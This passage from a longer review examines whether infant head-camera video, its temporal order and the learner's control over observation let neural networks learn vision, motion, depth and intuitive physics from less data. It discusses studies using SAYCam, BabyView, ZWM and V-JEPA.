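Natural order may help when the stream spans months. In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network benefits from seeing babies' views in order of age, from youngest to oldest. They had about 40 hours of head-camera video from each of three age groups (2–4, 6–8 and 10–12 months).

In one study, networks trained in three stages. Some received one age group per stage, either from youngest to oldest or in reverse, while others received a mixture of ages at every stage. On tests such as recognising actions, networks trained in the natural order did best, those given the mixture came second, and those trained in reverse did worst. The comparison between natural and reverse order is particularly strong evidence that order made a difference, since both used the same age groups.

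The youngest babies' videos change slowly and show relatively simple scenes. To test whether this explained the advantage of natural order, the researchers trained on single frames instead of clips, and chose frames with a similar number of edges from each age group. Both changes made the difference between natural and reverse order much smaller. Starting with slow, simple material therefore seems to matter more than following a baby's development. An engineer might get the same benefit by sorting ordinary videos from simple to complex, an approach called curriculum learning.

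Order also mattered less with more training steps and more passes over the footage. If extra training on the same footage can largely replace a good order, a good order saves more computation than data. The experiment used ordinary offline training within each stage, so it isn't evidence against the finding that training in natural order over minutes is harmful.

### Do brains shuffle their own experience?

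Children live through each day only once, but their brains may replay it later. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is essential for forming memories of events. In rats, many of its cells fire only when the animal is in a particular place. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Later studies found that the hippocampus can replay whole routes in a fraction of the time the rat took to run them.

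In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that this replay prevents catastrophic forgetting. In their theory, the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and reactivates them over time, so the cortex can learn slowly from a mix of new and old experiences without overwriting what it already knows.

If the theory is right, a child's cortex learns from replayed experience as well as from the natural stream, and it may train on parts of the same day many times. This would make repeated passes more realistic than Bowers's objection suggests, though it would hardly amount to 400 passes through a complete recording. Replay would also preserve some structure that shuffling photographs destroys, because a replayed route keeps neighbouring places together even if the next route comes from another day. In that respect, it resembles training on shuffled clips. However,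 most of the direct evidence comes from adult rats running through mazes. We don't know how much infants' brains replay what they have seen, or whether this helps them learn to recognise objects.

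## Does video teach networks to recognise objects from less data than photographs do?

A network can use information about which frames were close together in time even if its training data are shuffled, so video might be better training material than photographs whether or not natural order helps. One way to test this for object recognition is to compare a network trained on children's head-camera video with one trained on photographs, but the two kinds of data differ in much more than timing. A cleaner way is to train two networks on the same video and give only one of them information about which frames were close together.

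### Recordings from children's heads

Much of this research uses SAYCam, a collection of head-camera recordings from three children, S, A and Y. Their families recorded an hour or two a week, starting when the children were about 6 months old and ending by 31 months. Orhan and Lake (2024) used 472 hours of these recordings in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*. The 194 hours that came from S equal about 18 days of waking time for a child who is awake 11 hours a day.

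The SAYCam footage is often blurry, and the camera's narrow vertical view tends to miss the children's hands. Long and colleagues collected BabyView to fix these problems. Their first release contains 868 hours from 31 families, filmed at higher resolution with a camera on a child's safety helmet. The picture is tall enough to show both an adult's face and the toy in the child's hands, and sensors record the head's movements. Parents still decided when to film and left out bath time.

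### Frames against photographs

Orhan and Lake trained their networks with a self-supervised method that learns to match altered views of the same picture. They took five frames a second from SAYCam, about 9 million in all, and treated each as a separate picture. The networks could not use the links between frames over time, so the experiment tests only whether everyday scenes make good training pictures. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network, also without labels, on all of ImageNet and on random parts of it.

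They then gave the networks nine tests, mostly of object recognition. On average, the network trained on all of SAYCam reached 70% of the score of the network trained on all of ImageNet, while an untrained network reached 19%. A network trained on a random tenth of ImageNet also reached 70%, so 128,000 photographs were about as useful as 9 million video frames.

That is 70 frames for every photograph, but this ratio exaggerates the difference because frames a fifth of a second apart are often near-duplicates. The network trained only on S's recordings did as well as the one trained on all three children's recordings, though it used well under half the frames.

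Long and colleagues found that more and sharper video made little difference to accuracy. They trained networks from scratch with the DINOv2 method and tested them on ImageNet with a linear probe. Accuracy was 52.5% after training on SAYCam and 52.2% after training on a similar amount of BabyView. Combining the two raised it to 53.3%, and adding about 400 more hours of BabyView left it unchanged. A network trained on ImageNet photographs reached 77.6%.

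Long and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a network would need more than 10 million hours of such video to match the one trained on ImageNet. A child would take about 2,500 years to see that much. Orhan projected only 20,000 hours, but assumed a larger network, sharper frames and further training of the whole network on labelled photographs. Long and colleagues kept the network's size fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of it.

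The test also favours training on photographs, since a network trained on ImageNet has already seen the kind of picture in the test. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, instead tested networks on labelled frames from S's recordings and on videos of toys. Networks trained on SAYCam sometimes did better than one trained on ImageNet. However, familiarity with the kind of picture probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On photographs from outside ImageNet, where the task was to label every pixel, Long and colleagues' best network trained on head-camera video scored 23.8 out of 100, and the one trained on ImageNet scored 34.7. Like ImageNet's, though, these were photographs that people had chosen to take.

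### Learning what things are called

Children also learn the names of objects, though the people they learn from are often talking about something else. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks could learn words from 863 hours of BabyView video and the speech in it. They trained one kind of network to match pictures with words and another to write captions. They also trained both kinds on adults' head-camera video, on instructional videos and on photographs with written captions, using similar numbers of pictures and sentences.

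Lin and colleagues measured how well the words fitted the pictures using an existing network that rates the similarity between a picture and a sentence. They compared its ratings for the real pairs with its ratings after randomly re-pairing the pictures and sentences. A score of 0 means the two sets of ratings look the same, and 1 means they don't overlap at all. The captioned photographs scored 0.92, the instructional videos 0.19 and BabyView 0.01. By this measure, what people say around a baby has almost no connection with what the camera shows at that moment.

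In a test of nouns and adjectives where guessing would give 50%, the picture-matching network scored 53.4% after training on BabyView, 60.6% after the instructional videos and 68.8% after the captioned photographs. The caption-writing network scored lower with each dataset, and its 51.2% after BabyView was barely better than guessing.

Mismatched speech is one obvious explanation for BabyView's low score. When Lin and colleagues gave every photograph a random caption, the picture-matching network's score fell to 49.2%. When they did this to only three quarters of the photographs, it scored 64.3%, far above the BabyView result. A network can apparently learn despite a lot of irrelevant language if the rest describes the pictures well. BabyView's speech may match its pictures less than a quarter of the time, or the pictures themselves may be harder to learn from. The experiment can't separate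 these explanations because it used carefully chosen photographs throughout.

Despite these results, head-camera video can be useful for learning words. The earlier network that trained on 61 hours of one child's recordings learned to match some words with objects. Lin and colleagues' test is more demanding, since it includes rare words and cartoons as well as realistic pictures.

### What people add to photographs

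Someone who photographs a teapot makes it easier to recognise by choosing it as the subject, moving until it fills the middle of the frame and probably deleting the blurry attempts. The makers of ImageNet then balanced the categories. These choices affect what a self-supervised network can learn, even though they aren't recorded as labels.

One advantage of photographs is that they tend to centre an object, which improves positive pairs, the pairs of views that a network is trained to represent alike. Two random crops of a photograph of a teapot will usually both contain part of the teapot, so matching them teaches the network something about teapots. With two random crops of a frame from a toddler's camera, one could easily show a cupboard door and the other a patch of floor. Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Stable Self-Supervised Object Representations in Unconstrained Egocentric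 Video*, draw the same contrast between ImageNet, where one object usually stands out against a clear background, and head-camera video, where objects crowd together and block one another.

The variety of the images also matters. Orhan and colleagues passed equal numbers of pictures from ImageNet and from S's recordings through a large network, and found less variation among the video frames. Orhan and Lake noticed that their SAYCam networks relied too heavily on backgrounds, and that networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same fault. They suggest that a network needs training images of objects against many backgrounds before it can separate the two, so recordings in which the kettle is always on the same worktop would help little.

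Comparisons between ImageNet and raw video are seriously confounded, because the two differ in human selection as well as in whether the pictures move. Selection can matter a great deal even without video, as it did with DINOv3's Instagram photographs.

Orhan and Lake trained two other reference networks that give some idea of how much variety alone contributes. One was trained on 200 hours of short YouTube clips of people performing hundreds of different actions, and the other on 200 hours of adults' head-camera video. The first reached 75% of the ImageNet network's score and the second 66%, compared with 70% for the network trained on S's recordings. The YouTube clips must show thousands of homes and streets, yet training on them closed only about a sixth of the gap between S's recordings and ImageNet. The clips centre on actions rather than objects, so centring and balance could account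 for much of the rest of the gap.

Earlier attempts to make networks trained on video match those trained on photographs changed the video as well as the learning method. VITO, which Nikhil Parthasarathy and colleagues introduced in 2023, learned from videos selected to resemble ImageNet in their range of subjects. It narrowed the gap on image tests and recognised distorted pictures better than networks trained on photographs. But the videos and photographs came from different collections, so some of the benefit may have come from the choice of videos.

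DoRA, which Shashanka Venkataramanan and colleagues introduced in 2024, learned from a single long video of a walk through a city. It finds objects, follows them from frame to frame and uses the tracks to make different views for training. Training on one such video rivalled training on ImageNet on several tasks, which seems like strong evidence that video saves data, although a walking tour is unusually rich video. New people, shop fronts and vehicles keep appearing as the person filming moves through busy streets, whereas a baby may spend an hour in a high chair.

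### The same footage, with and without time

Training both networks on the same video removes the difference in selection. Orhan, Wang and colleagues did this with S's 194 hours of video in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024). They trained one masked autoencoder on single frames and another, with the same architecture, on 16-frame clips lasting about four seconds each. The second network could fill in a hidden patch from what was visible there a moment earlier or later.

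The researchers then trained both networks further on 2% of ImageNet's labelled photographs, about 25 for each category. The clip-trained network reached 69% accuracy and the frame-trained one 57%. The clip-trained network also did better on altered pictures, with 34% against 30%. Its lead was largest, at 12 points, on pictures repainted with a different texture, which suggests that it relied more on shape. Young children also tend to rely on shape, so this result is promising for the link claim.

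A 12-point gain could be equivalent to collecting around fifty times as much video, based on Orhan's 2021 experiments, in which ten times as much footage raised accuracy by about seven points at most. The real saving is probably smaller, because larger networks gain more from each extra hour of video and this network was large. Researchers could measure the saving directly by training both networks on increasing amounts of video and comparing how much each needs to reach the same score.

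The comparison isn't perfectly controlled either. The clip-trained network had to fill in 90% of each clip, while the frame-trained one had to fill in 80% of each frame, and Orhan and colleagues say this might explain some of the difference. The clip-trained network also needed a 16-frame input, so it processed 16 copies of every photograph in the test.

### Recognising a cup from the other side

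Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran a larger and more informative test on about 3,600 hours of adults' head-camera video. They took five frames a second, 64 million in total, and trained networks with and without slowness, on whole frames or on crops around the wearer's gaze. Eye trackers had recorded gaze for only 45 hours, so most crops were based on a program's estimate of where the wearer was looking.

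Their results let us compare slowness and cropping, separately and together. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes for ResNet-50, a standard network. COIL100 contains pictures of 100 objects from all sides, and the probe learns from one picture of each. Places365 tests recognition of scenes, such as kitchens. The last column averages five tests of fine distinctions, such as telling one model of car from another.

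| What the network learned from | ImageNet | COIL100 | Places365 | Fine distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frames, no slowness | 49.5% | 64.5% | 43.0% | 33.8% |
| Whole frames, with slowness | 49.0% | 75.6% | 44.3% | 33.8% |
| Gaze crops, no slowness | 48.6% | 69.7% | 40.3% | 34.9% |
| Gaze crops, with slowness | 49.6% | 80.1% | 43.0% | 38.4% |

Slowness added 10 or 11 points on COIL100, whether or not the researchers cropped the frames. The theory predicts this gain. Someone who walks past a teapot sees it from several sides within a few seconds, so a network that learns to represent those views alike should need fewer labels to recognise particular objects. After seeing one labelled picture of a new teapot's front, for example, it should recognise the same teapot from behind.

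ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. Slowness lowered it by half a point with whole frames and raised it by about one point with gaze crops. Slowness and cropping together scored less than a tenth of a point above the ordinary method. To do well on ImageNet, a network must put different teapots in the same category, and frames close together in time help little with that because they usually show the same teapot. A toddler faces the same difficulty with her three cups. She can learn that all the views of one cup belong together because she sees them close together in time, but she needs something else to connect them with a cup she has never seen.

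Slowness helped a little more when the probe had fewer labels. With only about 13 labelled photographs per ImageNet category, slowness raised the gaze-crop network's accuracy from 18.5% to 20.3%.

The results depend on the network. With a vision transformer, a more recent design, linking frames up to one second apart raised COIL100 accuracy from 78.8% to 86.9% but slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy, from 50.4% to 49.9%. With a three-second window, ImageNet accuracy fell to 48.1%. Schaumlöffel and colleagues don't know why. A longer window may more often pair frames that show different objects. The slowness objective also gave this network more similar representations of objects that occur in the same places, which could make those objects harder to tell apart.

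Differences in learning method may explain why temporal links added 12 points on ImageNet in Orhan and colleagues' test but almost nothing here. A contrastive method already learns to match altered copies of a frame, so it can learn which changes don't matter even without links across time. A masked autoencoder trained on single frames never compares two views, so it may gain more from temporal links. The tests also differed, because Orhan and colleagues adjusted the whole network with labelled photographs after pretraining.

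### Where the camera wearer looks

Cropping the video around the point where the camera wearer is looking helps with objects partly because it restores some of the centring that photographers provide. The wearer tends to look at something of interest, and the crop puts that object in the middle and removes much of the background.

Crop size affects accuracy. With slowness, a ResNet-50 trained on crops 112 pixels wide reached only 43.5% on ImageNet, probably because the crops cut off large parts of objects. It reached 50.6% with crops 336 pixels wide and 49.0% with whole frames, which were 540 pixels wide. Scene recognition improved steadily as the crops grew, from 38.6% to 44.3%, since a kitchen is easier to recognise when more of it is in view.

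Schaumlöffel and colleagues also checked whether the crops had to follow gaze or whether any crop of the right size would work. Cropping at the centre of the frame is a reasonable substitute, because people usually turn their heads towards what they are looking at. On three tests of recognising particular objects, ResNet-50 averaged 62.8% with centre crops and 67.0% with gaze crops. With crops chosen by a much simpler program that picks out eye-catching parts of a picture, it averaged 65.9%, so most of the gain over centre crops didn't depend on knowing where a person would look. For recognising categories, gaze crops beat centre crops by less than half a percentage point.

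Eye movements can also create misleading pairs, since a quick glance may move the crop from a teapot to a toaster. When the researchers paired frames only within periods of fairly steady gaze, the networks got better at recognising objects.

All this video came from 931 adults. It totals about five months of viewing, but no single person sees that many homes and workplaces in five months. The experiment therefore shows what temporal links add to varied footage, and they might add more or less to repetitive footage of one child's days.

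### Adding a baby's blurry eyesight

Newborns see a blurry and rather colourless world. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether starting with such images helps a network learn when combined with temporal continuity. Their method, CATDiet, starts with blurred, nearly grey pictures and gradually makes them sharper and more colourful. It also trains the network to represent neighbouring video frames similarly.

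In most of their training videos, the camera circles a single object, such as a chair or a toy bus. The test used new objects from the same ten categories. To measure robustness, the researchers also added noise, blur and other faults to the test pictures. They expressed the network's error rate on these pictures as a percentage of an older network's, so a score of 100 means the error rates are equal, and lower is better.

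| Training method | Accuracy on clear pictures | Error on spoiled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity only | 60.9% | 86.2 |
| Grey to colour only | 68.5% | 84.8 |
| Blurred to sharp only | 55.8% | 86.9 |
| All three | 72.9% | 72.0 |

Continuity alone improved both measures compared with a control network that learned only from crops of the same frame. But the full method did far better than continuity alone, so continuity alone doesn't explain most of its success. None of these networks combined the blur and colour schedules without continuity, so exactly how much continuity contributed to the full method's results is unknown.

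Cai and colleagues compared their colour schedule with three controls. The error on spoiled pictures was 84.8 with the original schedule, 87.3 with its stages shuffled, 90.8 with full colour throughout, and 94.1 with the schedule reversed. The gradual change therefore helped, but most of the improvement over full colour came from including the greyish pictures, which helped in any order except reverse.

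Cai and colleagues then used CATDiet as the first part of a longer training programme, which they ran on about 35,000 frames from S's recordings. With ResNet, accuracy on S's own objects rose from 54.9% with standard training to 63.0%. On clear ImageNet photographs from 15 categories, it fell slightly, from 75.2% to 74.6%, although the network did better on degraded ones. As in Schaumlöffel and colleagues' experiment, there were real benefits, but hardly any on the ordinary photographs that networks trained on ImageNet recognise so well.

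Another experiment with the circling videos suggests that smooth motion matters little. Neighbouring training frames were about 36 degrees apart, a large jump, and doubling or halving that gap changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Replacing every other frame with an artificially warped copy reduced accuracy only from 83.0% to 82.4%. But when each frame was paired only with warped copies of itself, accuracy fell to 70.6%. Warping can't reveal the back of a chair, so the network seems to need real views from different sides and information that they show the same object. The last version also removed other real views from training, which may account for some of the drop.

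These videos also involve a good deal of human choice. Somebody picked each object, kept it in the middle of the picture and walked all the way round it. Cai and colleagues say it is still an open question how well their method would work on cluttered video that wasn't filmed this way.

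## Does video teach networks motion, depth and physical interaction from less data?

Temporal links might reduce the data needed for abilities that involve change and space, such as following motion or judging depth, more than for recognising objects. The most direct test so far is the Zero-shot World Model (ZWM), which Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. A world model learns to predict how a scene will change. "Zero-shot" means that ZWM performs its tasks without training on examples of them.

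### Predicting a frame from a tenth of it

The training program picks two frames from a video, 150 to 450 milliseconds apart, and divides each into 1,024 small square patches. ZWM receives the whole first frame but only a random 10% of the second, or about 102 patches, and has to predict the rest. If f₁ and f₂ are the two frames, m(f₂) is the set of revealed patches and Ψ is the network, training minimises the average of

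‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, m(f₂))‖²

which is the squared difference between the real and predicted pixels.

Suppose a hand pushes a mug to the right between the two frames. A few scattered patches of the second frame can't show what the whole mug looks like, so ZWM has to get the mug's appearance from the first frame. But the first frame doesn't show how far the mug will move. If one of the revealed patches contains a bit of the handle in its new position, ZWM can infer the movement and draw the rest of the mug to match.

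A few patches can convey most of the motion. Aw and colleagues measured the prediction error on parts of the second frame that they never revealed. Revealing 10 patches elsewhere in the frame reduced this error by 65%, and revealing 10% of the patches reduced it by about 90%.

### Moving one patch

After training, the researchers can find the outline of a mug in a single picture by testing what would move with it:

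1. They give ZWM the picture as the first frame.
2. They take a patch of the mug and place it 25 to 35 pixels away in a second frame that is otherwise almost entirely hidden.
3. They reveal the corners of the second frame unchanged, which indicates that the camera has not moved.
4. ZWM predicts the rest of the second frame. In the training videos, the parts of an object usually moved together, so it tends to draw the whole mug in the new position and leave the table where it was.
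5. A program compares the prediction with the original picture and marks every point that moved.
6. The researchers repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.

The method applies the cue of common fate to a movement that never happened.

Step 5 requires optical flow, a record of where each point in one frame has gone in the next, which ZWM can also supply. The researchers add a small white dot to the first frame and run the network with and without it. The point under the dot has moved to the place where the two predictions differ most. To judge depth, they do the same with two pictures taken at the same moment by side-by-side cameras. Nearer points shift more between the two pictures, as they do when an observer moves sideways.

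### What ZWM learned from children's video

Aw and colleagues trained ZWM on 868 hours (about 11 weeks of waking time) of BabyView, head-camera recordings from young children. They trained another version on about 7,000 hours of more varied video and compared both with supervised networks, which had learned from labelled examples.

In the table, the flow score is the share of points that a network placed correctly, averaged over five margins of error from 1 to 16 pixels. In the depth test, a network picks which of two points is further away, so guessing would give 50%. The segment score measures overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 100. Where ZWM has two numbers, the first is for a network with 170 million weights and the second for one with a billion.

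| Test | ZWM, children's video | ZWM, varied video | Supervised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical flow | 61.6% / 65.0% | 71.3% / 74.0% | 62.5% (best with two frames) |
| Relative depth | 94.2% / 89.3% | 98.1% / 96.1% | 89.3% (one picture), 100% (two) |
| Object segments | 49.6 / 50.0 | 52.2 / 61.0 | 50.6 (Mask2Former), 62.2 (SAM 2) |
| Short-range physics | 94% / 95% | 98% / 100% | none |

These are impressive results for a network that had no labels, though some of the comparisons favor it. CoTracker3, one of the supervised flow networks, normally follows points through a whole video. It scored 74.5% that way, but only 58.0% with two frames. In the depth test, ZWM had two pictures, so the fairest comparison is with the supervised network that scored 100%. That test also has only 103 questions, and the two sizes of ZWM differ by just five answers.

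The physics test uses 100 pairs of frames in which a hand moves one or two objects, for example by pulling away a support or pushing one object into another. ZWM receives the first frame, a patch that shows where the hand went, and some patches of unchanged background. Its prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame, so an object only has to move in roughly the right way. On a stricter scale, where predicting no change scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1, the larger network scored 0.84.

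ZWM also didn't need hundreds of passes through the video. It trained on 102 million pairs of frames from recordings that contain about 94 million frames, or roughly one pair per frame. Its depth judgements reached 80% of their eventual improvement after less than 5% of the training. However, those early pairs came from all 868 hours, so a twentieth of the video might not have been enough for the same gain.

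### One child's video, in order

Aw and colleagues also trained ZWM on 132 hours of video from one child aged 9 to 30 months. On most tasks, this version performed about as well as the one trained on video from all the children. Repetitive footage may be less of a problem for these tasks than for recognising categories. A child who sees one mug pushed, lifted and turned can learn that its parts move together, and that lesson also applies to a teapot.

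In a further test, the researchers trained the network on a single pass through this child's recordings, from the youngest age to the oldest. They cut the video into ten-second clips and shuffled them only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day. All these versions performed similarly to the one trained on fully shuffled video.

Keeping the recordings in their natural order over months therefore neither helped nor hurt ZWM, while other networks lost a lot of accuracy when they trained in order. One possible reason is that ZWM learns about motion, which follows much the same rules in the kitchen as in the garden. The shuffling also removed some of the natural order over minutes, which causes the worst problems. The single pass also reused frames. One child's recordings contain about 14 million frames, so 102 million pairs would use each frame as a starting point about seven times.

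### The same video with a different objective

To test whether ZWM's success came from the video or the training task, Aw and colleagues changed how much of each frame they hid. When they revealed 55% of both frames, the network saw the same total number of patches as before, but the flow score fell from 61.6% to 48.2%, the depth score from 94.2% to 73.8% and the segment score from 49.6 to 21.3. When they revealed only 10% of each frame, the flow and depth scores also fell, but the segment score fell only to 47.9.

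All these networks received pairs of neighbouring frames from the same children, so they had the same information about change over time. But a network given half of the second frame can fill many of the gaps by copying from nearby patches, so its predictions depend much less on inferring what moved.

The researchers also trained V-JEPA 2, a video network from Meta, on the children's recordings. V-JEPA 2 learns to predict features, which are another network's description of the hidden parts of a clip, rather than pixels. On the physics test it scored 37%, worse than guessing, while the standard version, trained on far more video, scored 96%. It still learned something from the children's video, since a linear probe on its features reached 53% on ImageNet, about the same as Long and colleagues' networks.

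V-JEPA 2 doesn't produce pictures, so the researchers had to score it differently from ZWM on the physics test. The next table gives a better comparison because it uses one simple method for every network. The method finds matching points or parts of an object by looking for patches with similar features. The table includes DINOv3, which learned from the same video one frame at a time.

| Trained on children's video | Learned from | Optical flow | Relative depth | Object segments |
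|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZWM (170 million weights) | pairs of frames | 52.6% | 87.2% | 41.7 |
| DINOv3 | single frames | 34.9% | 72.8% | 48.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | clips | 21.5% | 68.0% | 37.3 |

ZWM did much better than DINOv3 on flow and depth, which supports the claim that temporal links help networks learn these abilities. The margin is approximate, because ZWM divided pictures into finer patches, which helps it locate points, and the depth scores come from slightly different sets of questions. But V-JEPA 2 could also use temporal links and did worse than DINOv3 on all three tests, so links in the data are evidently not enough without a learning objective that uses them well.

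DINOv3 found objects best in this comparison, even though it learned from single frames. ZWM matched it only when the researchers used their own method of moving a patch. Video may therefore be much less important for finding objects than for following them.

### What the researchers built in

ZWM had no labels, but the researchers designed the white dot, the shifted patch and the use of two cameras, and they knew in advance that nearby points shift more. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have given the brain similar procedures, which would take up little room in the genome. That is plausible, but ZWM doesn't show that a child could learn these procedures from experience.

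ZWM also lacks some abilities that children develop early. It processes only two frames, less than half a second apart, so it has no memory of a ball that has rolled behind a sofa and lacks object permanence, the understanding that the ball still exists. Its predictions blur when the future is uncertain. It can find the outline of a mug but can't group it with other mugs or name it.

ZWM also does not use the child's actions. The children's choices of where to look and what to pick up affected what the cameras recorded, but the network learned only from the resulting video. Its results therefore do not show whether control helps.

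### Detecting impossible events

Psychologists test babies' understanding of physics by showing them something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Babies tend to look longer at such events, which suggests that they expected something else. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) adapted this method for V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and measured its prediction error on each. They scored a pair as correct if the error was greater for the impossible video.

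V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on a test called IntPhys, and 66% and 62% of the time on two others, where guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer questions about videos in words, did only slightly better than untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting features is the key to V-JEPA's success. However, those three systems were also trained on different data from V-JEPA, and ZWM later learned about physical interactions by predicting pixels.

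The smallest training set that Garrido and colleagues tried contained 128 hours of instructional video, or about 12 days of a child's waking time. V-JEPA still scored above 70% on every physical property in this experiment. But the researchers kept the amount of computation fixed, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times. That is the equivalent of 30 years of video, far more than any child watches.

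V-JEPA was good at detecting when objects vanished or changed shape, but it was close to chance on collisions and on whether solid objects can pass through each other. Its performance also depended on the kind of training video, and it scored almost at chance on IntPhys when trained only on short clips of people doing things to objects, such as throwing or uncovering them.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on the result for small amounts of video. They used IntPhys2, a harder test with changing shadows and, in some videos, a moving camera. The network that Garrido and colleagues had trained on 128 hours scored only 54%. A V-JEPA network trained on all of SAYCam scored 50%, and V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours, scored 52%, while people scored 96%.

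V-JEPA therefore passed the simpler test after training on a few days' worth of video, but its successor failed the harder one even with thousands of times as much. A shortage of video is unlikely to be the main reason for that failure. Su and colleagues suggest that networks may also need information about the viewer's own movements, though they did not test this.

### Recognising actions

Video might help networks learn to recognise actions as well. In their 2024 study of recordings from S, one of the SAYCam children, Orhan and colleagues also tested whether their clip-trained network could name actions in new videos after being given up to 50 labelled examples of each action.

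The network, trained on video from one child's repetitive days, recognised actions about as well as one trained on 200 hours of varied YouTube clips. The researchers also trained on smaller portions of S's video and extrapolated from the trend to estimate that a hundred times as much video would raise accuracy by about 20 percentage points on one test and 15 on another.

To see whether motion mattered, they gave the same tests to the network trained on single frames. It did much worse than the clip-trained network on Something-Something V2, a test in which people perform set actions with many different objects, but better on Kinetics-700, a collection of ordinary YouTube clips. A network can often guess the action in such clips without registering any movement, because a swimming pool, for example, strongly suggests that somebody is swimming. Naming actions correctly is good evidence that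 a network has learned about motion only if the test rules out such hints.

When the researchers hid the middle four frames of a 16-frame clip from another child, the clip-trained network could also fill them in, often with plausible frames in which objects had shifted to fit the camera's movement.

The results for ordinary object recognition are less certain. In one version of the paper, the clip-trained network scores only 47% on ImageNet, ten points below the frame-trained one, which reverses the 12-point gain from temporal links. The 12-point figure is therefore too uncertain to use in estimating how much less video a network needs when it learns from temporal links.

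### What photographs can teach about depth and motion

Networks trained on photographs learn a lot about depth from the clues in single pictures. Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear probe to estimate distances from DINOv3's frozen features. Its typical error on indoor scenes was about 0.31 metres, compared with 0.37 with DINOv2's features. The probe needed pictures labelled with true distances, but it was so simple that most of the relevant information must already have been in the features.

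DINOv3 can also follow objects through a video. A program was given the outlines of objects in the first frame and carried them forward by matching patches with similar DINOv3 features. It scored 83.3 out of 100 on a standard test, although DINOv3 was not trained on video. Yet when Aw and colleagues tested a smaller version of DINOv3 on optical flow, it scored only 37.5%. Following an outline requires only rough matches, while the flow test measures accuracy to within a few pixels. Aw and colleagues also used much smaller images.

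Photographs seem to teach networks less than video does about how things move. On Something-Something V2, a classifier using DINOv3's features recognised 70.8% of actions, compared with 75.4% for the video network V-JEPA 2. On a version of Kinetics, DINOv3 was ahead by 88.2% to 84.3%. V-JEPA 2's lead of about five points on the first test is fairly small, partly because the classifier could compare DINOv3's features from different frames and learn about motion from the labelled videos. The lead also doesn't measure how much data video saves. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the paper that introduced the network, warns that such comparisons are not direct because the networks learned from different data.

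The difference is greater when a task requires several views of a scene to fit together. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recover a scene's layout from the frozen features of other networks. In large, cluttered scenes, DINOv2's features gave slightly better depth estimates than V-JEPA's (an error of 0.53 against 0.61). But the error in placing points in a shared three-dimensional space was 2.81 for DINOv2 and 1.58 for V-JEPA. V-JEPA also did much better at recovering the camera's position and direction.

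Some of this gap may come from how the networks handle the test videos. V-JEPA processes frames together, while DINOv2 processes each one alone and the small network has to combine them. Huang and colleagues used existing networks that also differed in their training data, so they could not isolate the effect of learning from video.

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) found an even larger gap in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*. Their task is to pick the odd one out from two views of one object and one view of another. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, people scored 78.9% and DINOv2 scored 28.5%. VGGT, a network trained on multiple views of the same scenes, scored 83.0%.

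VGGT uses DINOv2 to process each picture before combining the views, so features learned from photographs can support human-level performance if a network learns how to relate them across views. But VGGT also had training targets that ordinary video lacks, including the depth of each point and the position of each camera. Bonnen and colleagues compare these targets to the information people get from having two eyes and feeling their own movements. VGGT learned from sets of views rather than a continuous stream, so its success is evidence that it helps to see a scene from several places, which a child could do by walking around it.

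## Why should choosing one's own observations save data, and does it do so in machines?

According to the control claim, a child learns more from a given amount of data because she can choose to keep looking at a cup, turn it over or push it off the table. Mathematical arguments support this claim under certain conditions, and researchers have begun to test it with robots and game-playing programs.

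### Seven tries instead of a hundred

Suppose a toddler wants to find out how far a cup can stick out over the edge of a table before it falls. The answer is a threshold t, a fraction of the cup's width between 0 and 1. Each time she puts the cup down, she learns only whether it falls.

If she tries n positions at random, the furthest one at which the cup stays put will on average be about 1/(n + 1) short of t, so she needs about 100 tries to get within 0.01. She learns nothing from most of them, because once she has seen the cup stay at 0.4, she already knows it will stay at 0.2.

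She could instead start at 0.5 and then always try the middle of the remaining range. Each try halves that range, so after k tries its width is 2⁻ᵏ. Seven tries narrow it to 1/128, which is less than 0.01. To get within 0.001, she would need ten chosen tries or about 1,000 random ones. In general, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε random tries but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones.

A saving this large is possible only if each answer rules out a good share of the remaining possibilities. In 2005, the computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta described problems in which no question does this. In one of them, an unknown straight line divides points around a circle into two groups, and it might cut off any single point from all the others. A learner who asks about a point and finds it in the larger group can rule out only the lines that cut off that point alone. With 100 points, the learner may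 have to ask about nearly all of them, so choosing is hardly better than asking at random. A child trying to find the one leaky cup among 100 by filling them with water has the same problem.

Many real problems fall somewhere in between. A child learning which positions of a tap let water through first has to stumble on one that works. Then she can find the limits by repeatedly halving the range where each could lie. Unreliable answers also reduce the saving, especially near a boundary, as when a cup close to its tipping point sometimes falls and sometimes doesn't.

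The theory is mainly about labels. In the version closest to image recognition, the learner has a large collection of unlabelled examples, and only the labels it requests are counted. To locate t within 0.01, it still needs about 100 unlabelled examples, because it can only ask about positions in its collection. The toddler with the cup can create any example she likes, but when she points at something to find out its name, she has to have seen it first. Choosing her questions well could greatly reduce the number of names she needs to hear without reducing the hours she spends looking.

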